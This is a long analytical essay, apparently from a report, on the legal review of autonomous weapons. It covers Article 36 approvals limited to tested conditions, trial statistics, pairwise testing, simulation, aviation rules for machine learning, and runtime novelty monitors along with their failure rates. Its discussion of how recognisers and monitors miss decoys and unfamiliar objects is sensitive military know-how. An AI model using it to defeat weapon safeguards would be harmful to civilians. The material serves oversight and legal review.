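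Nathan Wood argues that autonomous weapons can be lawful in towns too. He imagines an enemy headquarters with five to ten civilians inside, and supposes that proportionality would permit up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone would kill the soldiers but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that the attacker would have to use the drone, since it would kill fewer civilians.

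The conclusion is attractive if the only alternative is the bomb. But Wood treats the headquarters as the target and the mistaken shootings as incidental harm, whereas the ICRC regards each selection and engagement of a person as a separate attack. On that reading, a commander who expects the drone to select cleaners has a problem of distinction even if few people die. Wood's comparison also requires the attacker to know that the drone will kill only three to five civilians, which only tests in similar buildings could establish.

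## Approving a weapon only for tested conditions

Article 36 allows a reviewer to approve a weapon with restrictions, so the reviewer can approve it only for the conditions in which testers have shown that it works.

### Conditions in a legal review

Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and picks its own targets. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they send the vehicle only into conditions where it can comply with the principle of distinction. The checklist effectively defines an approved domain. But the example changes three conditions at once, so a reviewer with only those results would not know how the vehicle performs at low speed in the rain.

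A condition can also restrict targets. In Buchan's view, the rule against unnecessary suffering forbids using incendiary weapons against people but not against equipment. A reviewer should therefore approve an autonomous incendiary weapon only for use against structures and vehicles with nobody in or near them.

States already have a way to grant such approvals. Under Australia's guide, a reviewer can find that a weapon's use is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". The ICRC's guide advises reviewers to write their conditions into the rules of engagement or the weapon's operating procedures. Engineers can also build a condition into the weapon by making certain uses impossible. This works for a map boundary but not for civilian presence, which the weapon can't reliably sense.

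Buchan expects technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may limit the weapon to defensive purposes, to stable and predictable environments, or to use under direct human control at all times. With the last condition, the weapon would no longer be autonomous. If no condition is both technically possible and adequate, the reviewer may have to conclude that the weapon can't be fielded.

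Because a review covers only expected use, whoever describes that use can strongly influence the result. If a ministry tells the reviewer that a munition is for desert warfare, the reviewer has no reason to consider suburbs. If the approval then doesn't mention deserts, it will appear to cover other environments too. Expected use can also change, as it did when Patriot crews adopted automatic mode in 1991. A careful reviewer would therefore make the expected use a condition of the approval.

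A state that buys a weapon must review it too, and can't rely on the seller's opinion or on another state's review. Britain reviews even equipment already in service with another state's forces. If the weapon uses machine learning, the buyer also needs the seller's test data, because good results in the desert where the seller tested it are weak evidence of how it will perform in the buyer's forests.

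### How many trials a condition needs

Suppose a reviewer wants evidence that a weapon picks the wrong object less than 1% of the time in open desert by day. If the weapon's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate at which n trials would still pass without a failure 5% of the time. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n.

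Testers therefore need about 300 trials without a failure for a bound of 1%, and about 3,000 for a bound of 0.1%. If they plan to tolerate one failure, they need about 474 trials for the 1% bound. The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, so a weapon that completes 300 trials without a failure may fail much less than 1% of the time.

The 1% is an assumption, because IHL sets no maximum failure rate. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that predictability is a spectrum, so a ban on unpredictable weapons needs someone to choose a cut-off. They would weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the risk that the affected community will accept, and would leave the decision to a forum representing many interests. They admit that this community is hard to define internationally. The civilians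 who bear the risk have no say in the acceptable failure rate when it is set in a secret national review.

Trials also have to be independent. Three hundred frames from one flight past one lorry are closer to one trial than to 300, because they share the same light, angle and lorry. If testers make 30 flights and take ten frames on each, and all ten frames from a flight always succeed or fail together, they have run only 30 trials and the bound is about 10%.

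A domain contains many combinations of conditions. The table lists six parameters like those of the radar-hunting munition, with a few invented values for each.

| Parameter | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Desert, farmland, woodland, suburb | 4 |
| Light | Day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Weather | Clear, haze, dust | 3 |
| Target type | Four models of radar vehicle | 4 |
| Civilian traffic | None, light, heavy | 3 |
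| Countermeasures | None, decoys, jamming | 3 |

These make 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, or cells. At 300 trials per cell, testers would need 388,800 trials, which would take more than ten years at 100 trials every day.

Even with that much testing, if reviewers approved only the cells without a failure, the approved domain would depend partly on luck. A very good weapon that failed an average of once in 1,000 trials in every cell would have a 26% chance of at least one failure in any 300 trials, so it would miss the standard in about 336 cells through bad luck. A weapon that failed exactly 1% of the time in every cell would still pass in about 64.

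Engineers can reduce the number of cells if they understand why the weapon works, so a technical explanation has practical value in addition to a test record. If they can show that the munition's camera produces much the same image at dusk as at night, they can treat the two as one condition. That leaves 864 cells, still far too many to test one by one.

### What pairwise tests save

Software testers face the same growth in combinations and often use pairwise designs. They choose a small set of combinations in which every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. Woodland, for example, is tested with dusk, with dust, and with decoys, but not necessarily with all three together.

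The six parameters contain 166 such pairs of values. Terrain and target type alone make 16 pairs, so a design needs at least 16 cells, and about 20 cells can cover all 166. At 300 trials per cell, 20 cells take about 6,000 trials instead of 388,800.

Testing only 20 cells is adequate only if failures arise from one condition or from two together. Suppose the recogniser mistakes a crane lorry for a radar vehicle only in a suburb, at dusk and in haze. Terrain, light and weather make 36 combinations, and 20 cells can include at most 20 of them, so the testers could easily miss the dangerous one. A design that covered every combination of three conditions would need at least 48 cells, or 14,400 trials, and could still miss a failure that occurs only when four conditions combine.

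A conventional program with a fault usually fails every time it receives the same inputs, so a single run can expose the fault. A learned recogniser may fail on only 15% of the images from a given pair of conditions, so a single trial would miss the problem 85% of the time. Testers therefore still have to repeat the trials in each cell. If all 6,000 trials ran without a failure, the upper bound on the average failure rate across the 20 tested cells would be 0.05%, but the failure rate in the other 1,276 cells would remain unknown.

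Pairwise tests are therefore useful for finding problems, but they are a poor basis for approving a whole domain. A reviewer can approve the combinations of conditions that were tested, plus any others for which engineers can explain why the results should carry over. Without such an explanation, the approval should exclude an untested combination such as suburb, dusk and haze.

### Why one overall figure misleads

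A weapon's overall failure rate depends on how often it is used in each condition. Suppose a weapon fails in 1% of its engagements in desert and 15% in suburbs. If 90% of engagements take place in desert and the rest in suburbs, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15% = 2.4%. If only 40% take place in desert, it is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 15% = 9.4%.

A reviewer who allows a failure rate of up to 5% would approve the weapon on the first figure and reject the same weapon on the second. The overall rate reaches 5% when suburbs account for about 29% of engagements. The reviewer should not approve the weapon on condition that commanders stay below that share, because people in the suburbs would face the 15% rate however many strikes took place in the desert, and the duty to distinguish applies to each attack. At the 90/10 mix, 1,000 engagements would produce 24 failures on average, 15 of them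 from the 100 engagements in suburbs. The reviewer should ask for a failure rate in each condition, approve the weapon for the desert, and exclude the suburbs.

### How far field results can depart from the test

Testers can break down their results only by conditions they thought to record. A more general bound on the change in performance covers every difference between the test and the field, including those nobody noticed. Each of the weapon's decisions has a loss from 0, for a correct decision, to 1, for the worst mistake. Let P(A) be the probability that a test situation has some feature A, such as haze, and Q(A) the probability that a field situation has it. The total variation distance, d, is the largest gap between P(A) and Q(A) for any feature or combination of features. The expected loss in the field can differ from that in the test by at most d.

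To see why, imagine turning the test situations into the field situations by replacing some of them, where d is the smallest share that has to be replaced. In the worst case, the weapon made no mistakes in the situations removed and makes the worst possible mistake in every situation added, so the expected loss rises by d.

In the example above, going from a 90/10 mix to a 40/60 mix replaces half the situations, so d is 0.5, provided that the desert and suburban scenes stay the same. The bound allows the failure rate to rise from 2.4% to 52.4%, but the actual rate rises only to 9.4%. The bound is loose because it covers the worst case, in which each swap replaces certain success with certain failure. Here each swap replaces a 1% failure rate with a 15% one, so the rate rises by 0.5 × 14 = 7 points. Separate test results for each condition therefore allow a much tighter forecast, but only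 for mixes of the conditions tested.

If a weapon fails in 1% of tests, the bound alone guarantees a failure rate below 2% in the field only when d is less than 0.01. Dust, traffic, low sun and every other feature would then have to be almost exactly as common in the field as in the test, which no test range is likely to achieve.

Nobody can measure d before the weapon is used, because the field situations have not happened yet and the enemy will help to determine them. Even images from the field would not be enough to measure it by direct comparison. Two finite sets of images rarely share an image, so the comparison would suggest a distance of 1 even if both sets came from the same place. Observers can show that d is large. For example, if haze appears in 10% of the test images and 40% of a big sample from the field, d is roughly 0.3 or more. They have no similar way to show that d is small.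 A reviewer therefore can't calculate a safety margin from the bound, but can use it to see why the approval needs limits, since each limit that excludes situations unlike those in the test makes d smaller.

### What simulation can add

A simulator creates artificial scenes and sensor readings and runs the weapon's software on them. It could run 388,800 trials far faster than a test range could, and it can include situations that nobody could stage safely, such as a family driving past the radar as the munition dives. It is also good at finding failures, and engineers can trust any simulated failure that they reproduce on the range.

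Failure-free results from a simulator are much weaker evidence. A million trials without a failure put an upper bound of 0.0003% on the failure rate, but only in the simulated world. The failure rate in a real desert can exceed the simulated one by as much as the total variation distance between real and simulated scenes. If the simulator draws dust as an even grey haze and real dust comes in plumes, more runs won't reveal the difference.

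Testers can check a simulator by running real trials on a range under the same conditions. Suppose the simulator predicts a 2% failure rate for each of 20 combinations of conditions, and 300 real trials of each combination produce about six failures. Reviewers would then have some reason to trust the simulator for conditions between those tested, such as an intermediate level of visibility that never occurred on the range. The results would give them no reason to trust it in woodland if none of the 20 combinations included trees.

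Engineers may also use one simulator for both training and testing. The recogniser can then learn the simulator's quirks and score better on simulated images than on real ones. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a Royal Navy and Cranfield University proposal by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, includes the integrity of the simulated training environment among the things to check. It also suggests that a language model could assess risks across a vast number of scenarios. The model might identify cells that the testers had overlooked, but it can't supply the trial results.

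Blanchard and colleagues separate a probability from the strength of the knowledge behind it. An approval should also separate the two, and record which of its figures came from a test range and which from a simulator.

### How aviation regulators handle learned components

Civil aviation authorities approve safety-critical software before it flies, and they are now working out how to approve machine-learning components. Existing methods check software against written requirements, which works poorly when a program learns its behaviour from examples. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* examines the certification specifications for small aeroplanes and states that they do not adequately cover machine learning.

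EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposes a fuller approach called "learning assurance" in a concept paper on machine learning. This is planned work that must show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model performs well enough on unseen data within a stated domain. A maker first defines an operational domain for the whole system, such as an aircraft's landing aid, and then a more detailed ODD for the learned component inside it.

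Separating the domain of the whole system from that of its recogniser would be useful for weapons. A munition's operational domain might be "desert by day", while its recogniser's domain would need figures for image contrast, viewing angle and target size in pixels. Under EASA's approach, engineers use the detailed domain to decide what data to collect for training and what to monitor in operation. The whole system's domain can include limits that depend on one another, as the shuttle's speed limit depended on rainfall.

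EASA offers less help with moving from one domain to the other. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises the agency's framework for giving limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into evidence about the learned component. A weapon reviewer would have the same difficulty deciding what "good weather" means for a recogniser.

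The concept paper covers systems that assist a human and systems that act under a human's full oversight, but not yet systems with full authority to decide and act, which would include an autonomous weapon. For models trained on labelled examples, EASA will at first refuse applications whose learned components include items at either of aviation's two highest software assurance levels because, it says, methods for meeting some of its most demanding objectives do not yet exist. The paper also covers only models that are "frozen" at approval, which excludes components that keep learning in flight.

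EASA began turning this guidance into formal specifications on 10 November 2025, when it published a proposal on AI trustworthiness, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The consultation was to last three months, and the proposal was the first step of a longer rulemaking task, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. The act does not cover military AI, as Blanchard and colleagues note, so a defence ministry could use the method but would not have to.

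The industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a companion standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They set up their joint committee in 2019 and, as of August 2025, aimed to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). An undated EUROCAE list of deliverables shows the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. If the committee meets that target, the standard will have taken about seven years, even though it doesn't have to account for an enemy trying to make the aircraft fail.

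### When an approval no longer applies

Test results apply only to the version of the recogniser that was tested. Retraining it to reject a new type of decoy can change all its parameters, so the new version may reject the decoy but start to miss real radars in dust. The old version's 300 error-free trials do not show that the new version would pass the same trials.

Engineers don't always have to repeat the tests for a new version, because they can run it and the old version on the same recorded images. The new version can fail on an image only if the old one also failed or the two gave different answers. Its failure rate is therefore at most the old failure rate plus the rate of disagreement. If the old version failed on 1% of images from the approved domain and the two disagree on 0.5%, the new one fails on at most 1.5%. Measuring disagreement doesn't require anyone to label the images.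 The comparison is less useful for a munition that steers by what it recognises, because after the first disagreement the new version would steer it along a different path, producing images that aren't in the recordings.

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and Buchan counts an existing weapon as new after a material change. He would require a fresh review for defensive software modified to attack an enemy's network, but not for a drone made lighter to save fuel. A weapon with a retrained recogniser may select different objects, which is probably a material change on Buchan's test even though the weapon looks the same and does the same job. Reviewers can use the rate of disagreement to judge how different the retrained recogniser is.

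States differ on when to review an approved weapon again. Australia is extending its reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole service life, while Britain has said that any change in a system's use or capability will lead to a further review. Buchan rejects the idea that AI weapons need continuous review. A change in the law can also require a new review, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would oblige its parties to review again the weapons they had already approved.

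The evidence can also become outdated while the software stays the same, for example when the weapon goes to a new region or its operators lose practice. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), which deals with equipment safety, not legal review, covers both cases. Staff must assess the risks if training, crewing or maintenance falls short, and impose operating limits where necessary. They should also update the safety case after a material change in the equipment's design or operation, or in what people understand about it. The rules call for a review at least every two years, which could be far too slow for a weapon that receives new software every month.

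The same rules are less strict about use outside the approved conditions. If a unit plans to use equipment outside the parameters of its safety case, the rules only recommend that staff update the risk assessment to reduce any added risk. An updated assessment can't replace missing trials. If a weapon that relies on machine learning had never been tested in a suburb, the assessment could list the dangers of using it there but not show how often they would occur.

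A weapon that learns during use is harder to approve, because once it learns something it is no longer the version that reviewers approved. In principle, they could approve every behaviour that the weapon might learn before its next review, but they would then need software that confined its learning to that range and evidence that the confinement worked. Fifty munitions that learned from fifty different flights would also become fifty different weapons, each with its own failure rate. It would be much safer for the munitions to record sensor data, and for engineers to retrain the recogniser at home, test it and send out a new frozen version. This would delay updates, which matters if the enemy has just introduced a new decoy.

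Spayne and colleagues propose first giving an autonomous system interim accreditation for specific environments, and granting full accreditation only after long, well-documented and reliable use. The authorities could withdraw accreditation at any time. This is a research proposal, not British policy, and they were still testing it in interviews.

Provisional approval suits a weapon that uses machine learning better than a permanent certificate, but field experience accumulates slowly. Twenty missions without a failure only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 14% under similar conditions. Some failures may also go undetected. If a munition hits the wrong vehicle in a remote desert, there may be nobody left to report it. Provisional approval should therefore start with the conditions already tested on the range and expand only when new trials support it.

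## Detecting that the weapon has left its domain

Once a weapon is in flight, an approval limited to tested conditions helps only if a person or a component can detect when the weapon has left those conditions. A runtime monitor makes this check during operation, and a weapon that uses machine learning needs two kinds. A domain monitor compares measured values, such as position, time and satellite signal strength, with written limits. A novelty monitor scores how closely each sensor image resembles the training images and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

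A reviewer can read a domain monitor's rules and verify that the software applies them. A novelty monitor usually has no such rules, because the training data determine what counts as familiar, so the reviewer has to rely on tests of how often the monitor is wrong.

### Why a weapon needs both monitors

Suppose the radar-hunting munition is twenty minutes into its mission and inside its square, with 5 km visibility and a good satellite signal. A radar vehicle of an approved type is below it, but the crew have covered the vehicle with netting that appears in none of the training images. The domain monitor detects nothing wrong, so only the novelty monitor could raise an alarm. A few minutes later, the wind carries the munition over the edge of the square, where the desert looks the same and there is another radar of an approved type. Every image is now familiar, but the commander has not assessed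 this area, and only the domain monitor can detect that the munition has left the square.

An experiment on aircraft landing shows both mismatches in real data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a program to find the runway in images taken during an approach. Their declared domain limited the aircraft's position and tilt, and required clear daylight. They then added artificial fog, blur and noise to test images without changing the position data. The domain monitor could not detect any of these changes, even though the declared domain excluded fog, because the image collection had no weather data and the monitor checked only position and tilt.

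The training data had the reverse mismatch, with only about 64% of the 12,212 images inside the declared domain. The team removed the rest before training. Otherwise, the program would have learned from thousands of images taken where it was not supposed to work, and a novelty monitor built on the same images would have treated those places as familiar.

Their simple novelty monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and number of edges, and raised an alarm if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. Such a monitor could detect thick fog but would probably miss a new type of vehicle photographed in ordinary light, which is why most research uses scores from the recogniser itself.

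### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

Researchers call a recogniser's raw score for each class a logit. Let f_c(x) be the logit for class c when the input is image x. The softmax formula turns the logits into the recogniser's confidence percentages:

p_c(x) = e^(f_c(x)) / Σ_k e^(f_k(x))

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these percentages, and a low value suggests that the image is unfamiliar. This is the simplest score and still competitive, but it depends only on the differences between the logits. Suppose one image gets logits of 8, 2 and 1 for launcher, truck and tank, and another gets 1, −5 and −6. The differences are the same, so both images are classified as a launcher with 99.7% confidence, although the second matched every class much less strongly. Confidence of this kind is an unreliable warning, as the US Air Force found when its program stayed 90% confident while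 getting most overhead images wrong.

The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, include it among the monitors they compare. In its usual form it is

E(x) = −ln Σ_c e^(f_c(x))

and a higher energy suggests a less familiar image. The two images above have energies of about −8 and −1, so a threshold of −4 would accept the first and reject the second.

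The Mahalanobis distance uses the recogniser's features, the internal measurements from which it calculates the logits. Engineers record the average features μ_c of each class in training, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages. For a new image with features z, the distance is

D(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

This is the squared distance to the nearest class, with each feature scaled by its normal variation. If two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, a departure of 5 in the first adds 25 to the squared distance, while the same departure in the second adds 0.25.

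Ensemble disagreement requires several recognisers trained separately on the same task. If H is entropy, here a measure of how evenly a set of percentages is spread, the disagreement is

I(x) = H(average of the members' percentages) − average of H(each member's percentages)

Suppose two members each give an image a 50% chance of being a launcher and a 50% chance of being a truck. Both predictions are uncertain, but they match, so the disagreement is zero. If one member instead gives a 100% chance of a launcher and the other a 100% chance of a truck, the average is still 50/50, but the disagreement is at its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69.

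### How researchers measure a detector

Researchers test a novelty detector on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images and usually report two figures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen familiar image as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. FPR95 is the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, and lower is better. It is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

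FPR95 matters more than AUROC for a weapon, because a weapon has to use a threshold, and a method with a good AUROC can still have a very poor FPR95. *ClusterMine* (2025) reports results for CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images to written descriptions. On photographs of unfamiliar plants, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 87% but an FPR95 of 90%. Because familiar collections include some odd images, a threshold loose enough to accept 95% of the familiar images also accepted 90% of the plants.

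### Results on near and far novelty

Most of these tests use ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data. Far novelty means images that plainly differ from those classes, and near novelty means images that resemble them. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) follows the usual division, with iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and Textures as the far test sets and NINCO and SSB-hard as the near ones.

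*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on a strong image classifier and introduced a harder near set. The table compares the lowest FPR95 among the 21 detectors with two of the CLIP results in *ClusterMine*.

| Test set | Novelty | Best of 21 detectors | CLIP, softmax score | CLIP, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 1.2% | 16% | 90% |
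| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8% | 17% | 60% |
| Textures | Far | 21% | 41% | 31% |
| NINCO | Near | 17% | 49% | 65% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 33% | not reported | not reported |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 65% | not reported | not reported |

The "best of 21" column overstates how well detectors would perform in use, because the winning detector differs from row to row and was chosen after the results were known. A weapon's engineers have to choose one before they know what the weapon will encounter. However, some of the older test sets contain a few images of familiar classes, which makes detectors look worse than they are.

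The new set contains 655 photographs that ImageNet originally labelled as one of its 1,000 classes but that show something else, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. Each image had been mistaken for a known class, so the set is much harder than a random sample of new objects. It better indicates how a detector would handle a civilian vehicle that resembles a radar carrier, or a good decoy. With 655 images, the 65% has a margin of error of just under four percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between it and the other rows.

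Vision-language models initially did worse on this set, accepting between 72% and 87% of the unfamiliar images even with the best of seven standard scores. Rozumnyi and colleagues then gave the models names of other things an image might show, and an image was flagged as unfamiliar if it matched one of those names better than any known class. The lowest share of unfamiliar images accepted was about 51% with names generated by a language model and 6% with the correct names. The models could therefore distinguish most of the unfamiliar images when given the right names. Engineers can supply those names for decoys they have captured, but not for decoys the enemy has yet to build.

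In some tests, near novelty is no harder to detect than far novelty. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, *RankOOD* (2025) reports that the maximum softmax probability has an average AUROC of 80% on near sets and 78% on far ones. The best score also varies between tests. Mahalanobis beat softmax on Textures but did much worse on the plants. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) found that none of the recent CLIP-based detectors consistently beat the others on three harder benchmarks. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) also finds that rankings of such detectors do not transfer. A reviewer should therefore ask for results on the weapon's own sensor and targets rather than rely on a published ranking.

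General-purpose models that answer questions about images also do worse on unfamiliar data. *OODBench* (2026) found that the accuracy of GPT-4o, since superseded, fell from 93% on familiar images to 58% on one unfamiliar set and 42% on another. These figures measure accuracy on the task rather than the ability to detect unfamiliar images, but they are a reason to test such a model before using it as a monitor.

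### Aerial and radar images

A munition's sensors may view the ground from the air or use radar, so results on ordinary photographs may not apply to them. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RS-OOD*, say that existing detectors and benchmarks are poorly suited to remote-sensing images, because data are scarce, scenes contain structures at many scales, and conditions shift sharply. They report that their detector, which adapts a vision-language model with a few labelled examples, beats existing methods on several remote-sensing benchmarks. That is encouraging, but a reviewer cannot tell from a ranking against weaker methods how many unfamiliar objects the detector misses.

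Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes recorded as the sensor moves, and it works at night and through cloud. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses radar images of ten classes of military vehicle to distinguish images that are merely new from images that a recogniser misclassifies. The recognisers train on simulated images and then classify measured ones. Every measured image therefore comes from a new source, but the recogniser may still classify it correctly, and an alarm would then be a nuisance. Another test set shows vehicles from a higher angle, which shortens their radar shadows. An alarm would be useful there, because a recogniser that relies on those shadows could fail.

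Many weapons would also have to find objects in a wide scene before classifying them. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that AUROC and FPR95 can't show when such a system fails to detect an unfamiliar object. If the munition's software never detects a tent beside the radar, the tent gets no novelty score and triggers no alarm. The munition might then identify the radar correctly and still kill the people in the tent.

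### The same detector on two battlefields

Suppose a novelty detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and wrongly accepts 30% of unfamiliar ones, which is a little better than the best result on SSB-hard. If the weapon has 1,000 encounters and 100 are unfamiliar, the detector accepts 855 of the 900 familiar inputs and 30 of the 100 unfamiliar ones. Of the 885 inputs it accepts, 3.4% are unfamiliar.

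On another battlefield, 60% of the encounters are unfamiliar. The detector now accepts 380 of the 400 familiar inputs and 180 of the 600 unfamiliar ones, so 32% of the 560 accepted inputs are unfamiliar. Neither the detector nor its test results have changed. In general, if u is the unfamiliar share of encounters and m is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses, the unfamiliar share of accepted inputs is

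u × m / (u × m + (1 − u) × 0.95)

| Unfamiliar inputs missed | Share of accepted inputs that are unfamiliar, if 10% of encounters are | The same, if 60% of encounters are |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (plants) | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 16.9% (NINCO) | 1.9% | 21% |
| 30% (example) | 3.4% | 32% |
| 65% (Fi-ImageNet-1k) | 7.1% | 51% |

The recogniser may still classify an unfamiliar input correctly or reject it as a non-target, but the test results give little indication of how often it will do so. An approval that gives only the detector's FPR95 therefore omits u, which the commander also needs and which depends on the place, the civilians and the enemy.

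The alarm rate can indicate that the weapon has left its domain. On the first battlefield, the detector rejects 45 familiar and 70 unfamiliar inputs out of 1,000, so it raises an alarm in 11.5% of encounters. On the second, it does so in 44%. A headquarters that collected alarm rates from many munitions could notice the difference and stop launching them, but a single munition that meets three objects in half an hour has far too little data to detect it. This method also assumes that the detector still misses 30% of unfamiliar inputs. If the enemy has found a decoy that the detector nearly always accepts, the alarm rate will stay low even though the weapon has left its domain.

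### Limits in principle

Better engineering can reduce the miss rate, but a detector can learn only so much from familiar examples alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues define novelty detection as learnable if some algorithm, given more and more familiar examples, approaches the best performance possible for its type of model in every situation under consideration. They prove that this is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap.

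A shape under netting, for example, could be an approved radar or a decoy that produces exactly the same image. The best policy is to accept the image if decoys are rare and reject it if they are common. The training data contain no decoys, so they give no information about how common decoys are, and adding more pictures of real radars won't change that.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, if the range of possible unfamiliar data is wide enough. But they find conditions under which it is learnable, including for images whose content and style differ clearly from the familiar ones. This fits the benchmark results, where unfamiliar data can be easy to detect if it is very different from the familiar data, but usually isn't if the two are similar. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work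 everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) argues that the existing theory is too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. It distinguishes uniform learnability, which roughly means that one number of examples is enough in every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number can depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform standard. This corrects the theory but is of limited help to a weapon reviewer, who has to decide whether the examples already collected are enough for a battlefield nobody has seen.

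Guérin and colleagues raise a different objection, that novelty is the wrong thing to detect. Safety depends on whether the recogniser is wrong, and it can be wrong about familiar images and right about unfamiliar ones. They simulated a perfect novelty detector by telling it which images were unfamiliar, and tested it with two types of neural network on 27 sets of unfamiliar data. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the recogniser's errors in most tests, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the images had been distorted or deliberately altered to fool the recogniser.

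The exact percentage depends on the mixture of images. If a recogniser is wrong about all of 100 unfamiliar objects and 1% of 900 familiar ones, it makes 109 errors, and a perfect novelty detector misses the nine involving familiar objects, or 8%. Guérin and colleagues also show how hard it is to say where novelty begins. Doubling the brightness of test images cut accuracy from 94% to 80%, and quadrupling it cut accuracy to 38%, with no obvious point at which the images stopped being familiar.

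They would therefore judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard. This is the better standard for a weapon, and testers can apply it wherever they know the true identity of each object, but they still need unfamiliar test data.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the harshest criticism, arguing that the standard scores do not measure novelty. Softmax and energy scores reflect the weight the recogniser gives its known classes, and Mahalanobis distance reflects whether the features are unusual. A recogniser trained only to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a truck from a dog. When Li and colleagues trained one, it classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks, so no confidence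 threshold could have separated them.

A classifier can also assign low confidence to familiar images, for instance when they show two known objects at once. A radar parked beside a truck might trigger an alarm for that reason alone. Across 14 models and three test sets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

Li and colleagues find a weakness in each of the usual remedies. With enough familiar training data, the members of an ensemble also agree about unfamiliar images, so their disagreement becomes less useful. Training a recogniser to be unsure about a collection of other images improves detection on most test sets, but in their experiment it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. A munition trained this way could reject decoys better but recognise real radars in haze less well. An extra class for "anything else" works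 only if its examples resemble what the weapon later encounters. Detection also improves as models get larger, but slowly.

The argument is strongest when unfamiliar objects closely resemble familiar ones. The best detectors in the table missed only 1.2% of the unfamiliar plants, so a score can be very useful in practice even if it measures the wrong thing. But nobody can guarantee that every unfamiliar object a weapon encounters will differ from its targets as much as a plant differs from a household object.

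### Monitors as one of several layers

Defenders of monitoring can accept most of this, because an imperfect monitor can still make a weapon safer. Dario and colleagues recommend using several monitors in sequence. The domain monitor and a check on the raw image run before the recogniser, and an error monitor then examines the recogniser's internal features or its answer. By their definitions, all four scores described above belong to the error monitor, because they depend on how the recogniser has processed the image.

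They measure a monitor by its safety gain (the dangerous cases it stops), its residual hazard (the dangerous cases it lets through) and its availability cost (the safe cases it blocks). If every unfamiliar encounter counts as dangerous and every familiar one as safe, the detector in the example stops 70 of the 100 dangerous cases on the first battlefield and blocks 45 safe ones. On the second battlefield it stops 420 of 600 dangerous cases. It stops 70% of them on both, so the defenders are right that it is worth having. But what matters legally is the danger that remains, which is six times as great on the second battlefield (180 cases, compared with 30 on the first).

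Adding monitors reduces that remainder only if the monitors miss different inputs. Three monitors that each missed 30% of unfamiliar inputs independently would together miss 2.7%, and the unfamiliar share of accepted inputs on the second battlefield would fall from 32% to 4.5%. They would also reject about 14% of familiar inputs. Li and colleagues found that combining softmax with Mahalanobis helped on some test sets but gave no consistent advantage, which suggests that monitors built on the same recogniser often miss the same inputs.

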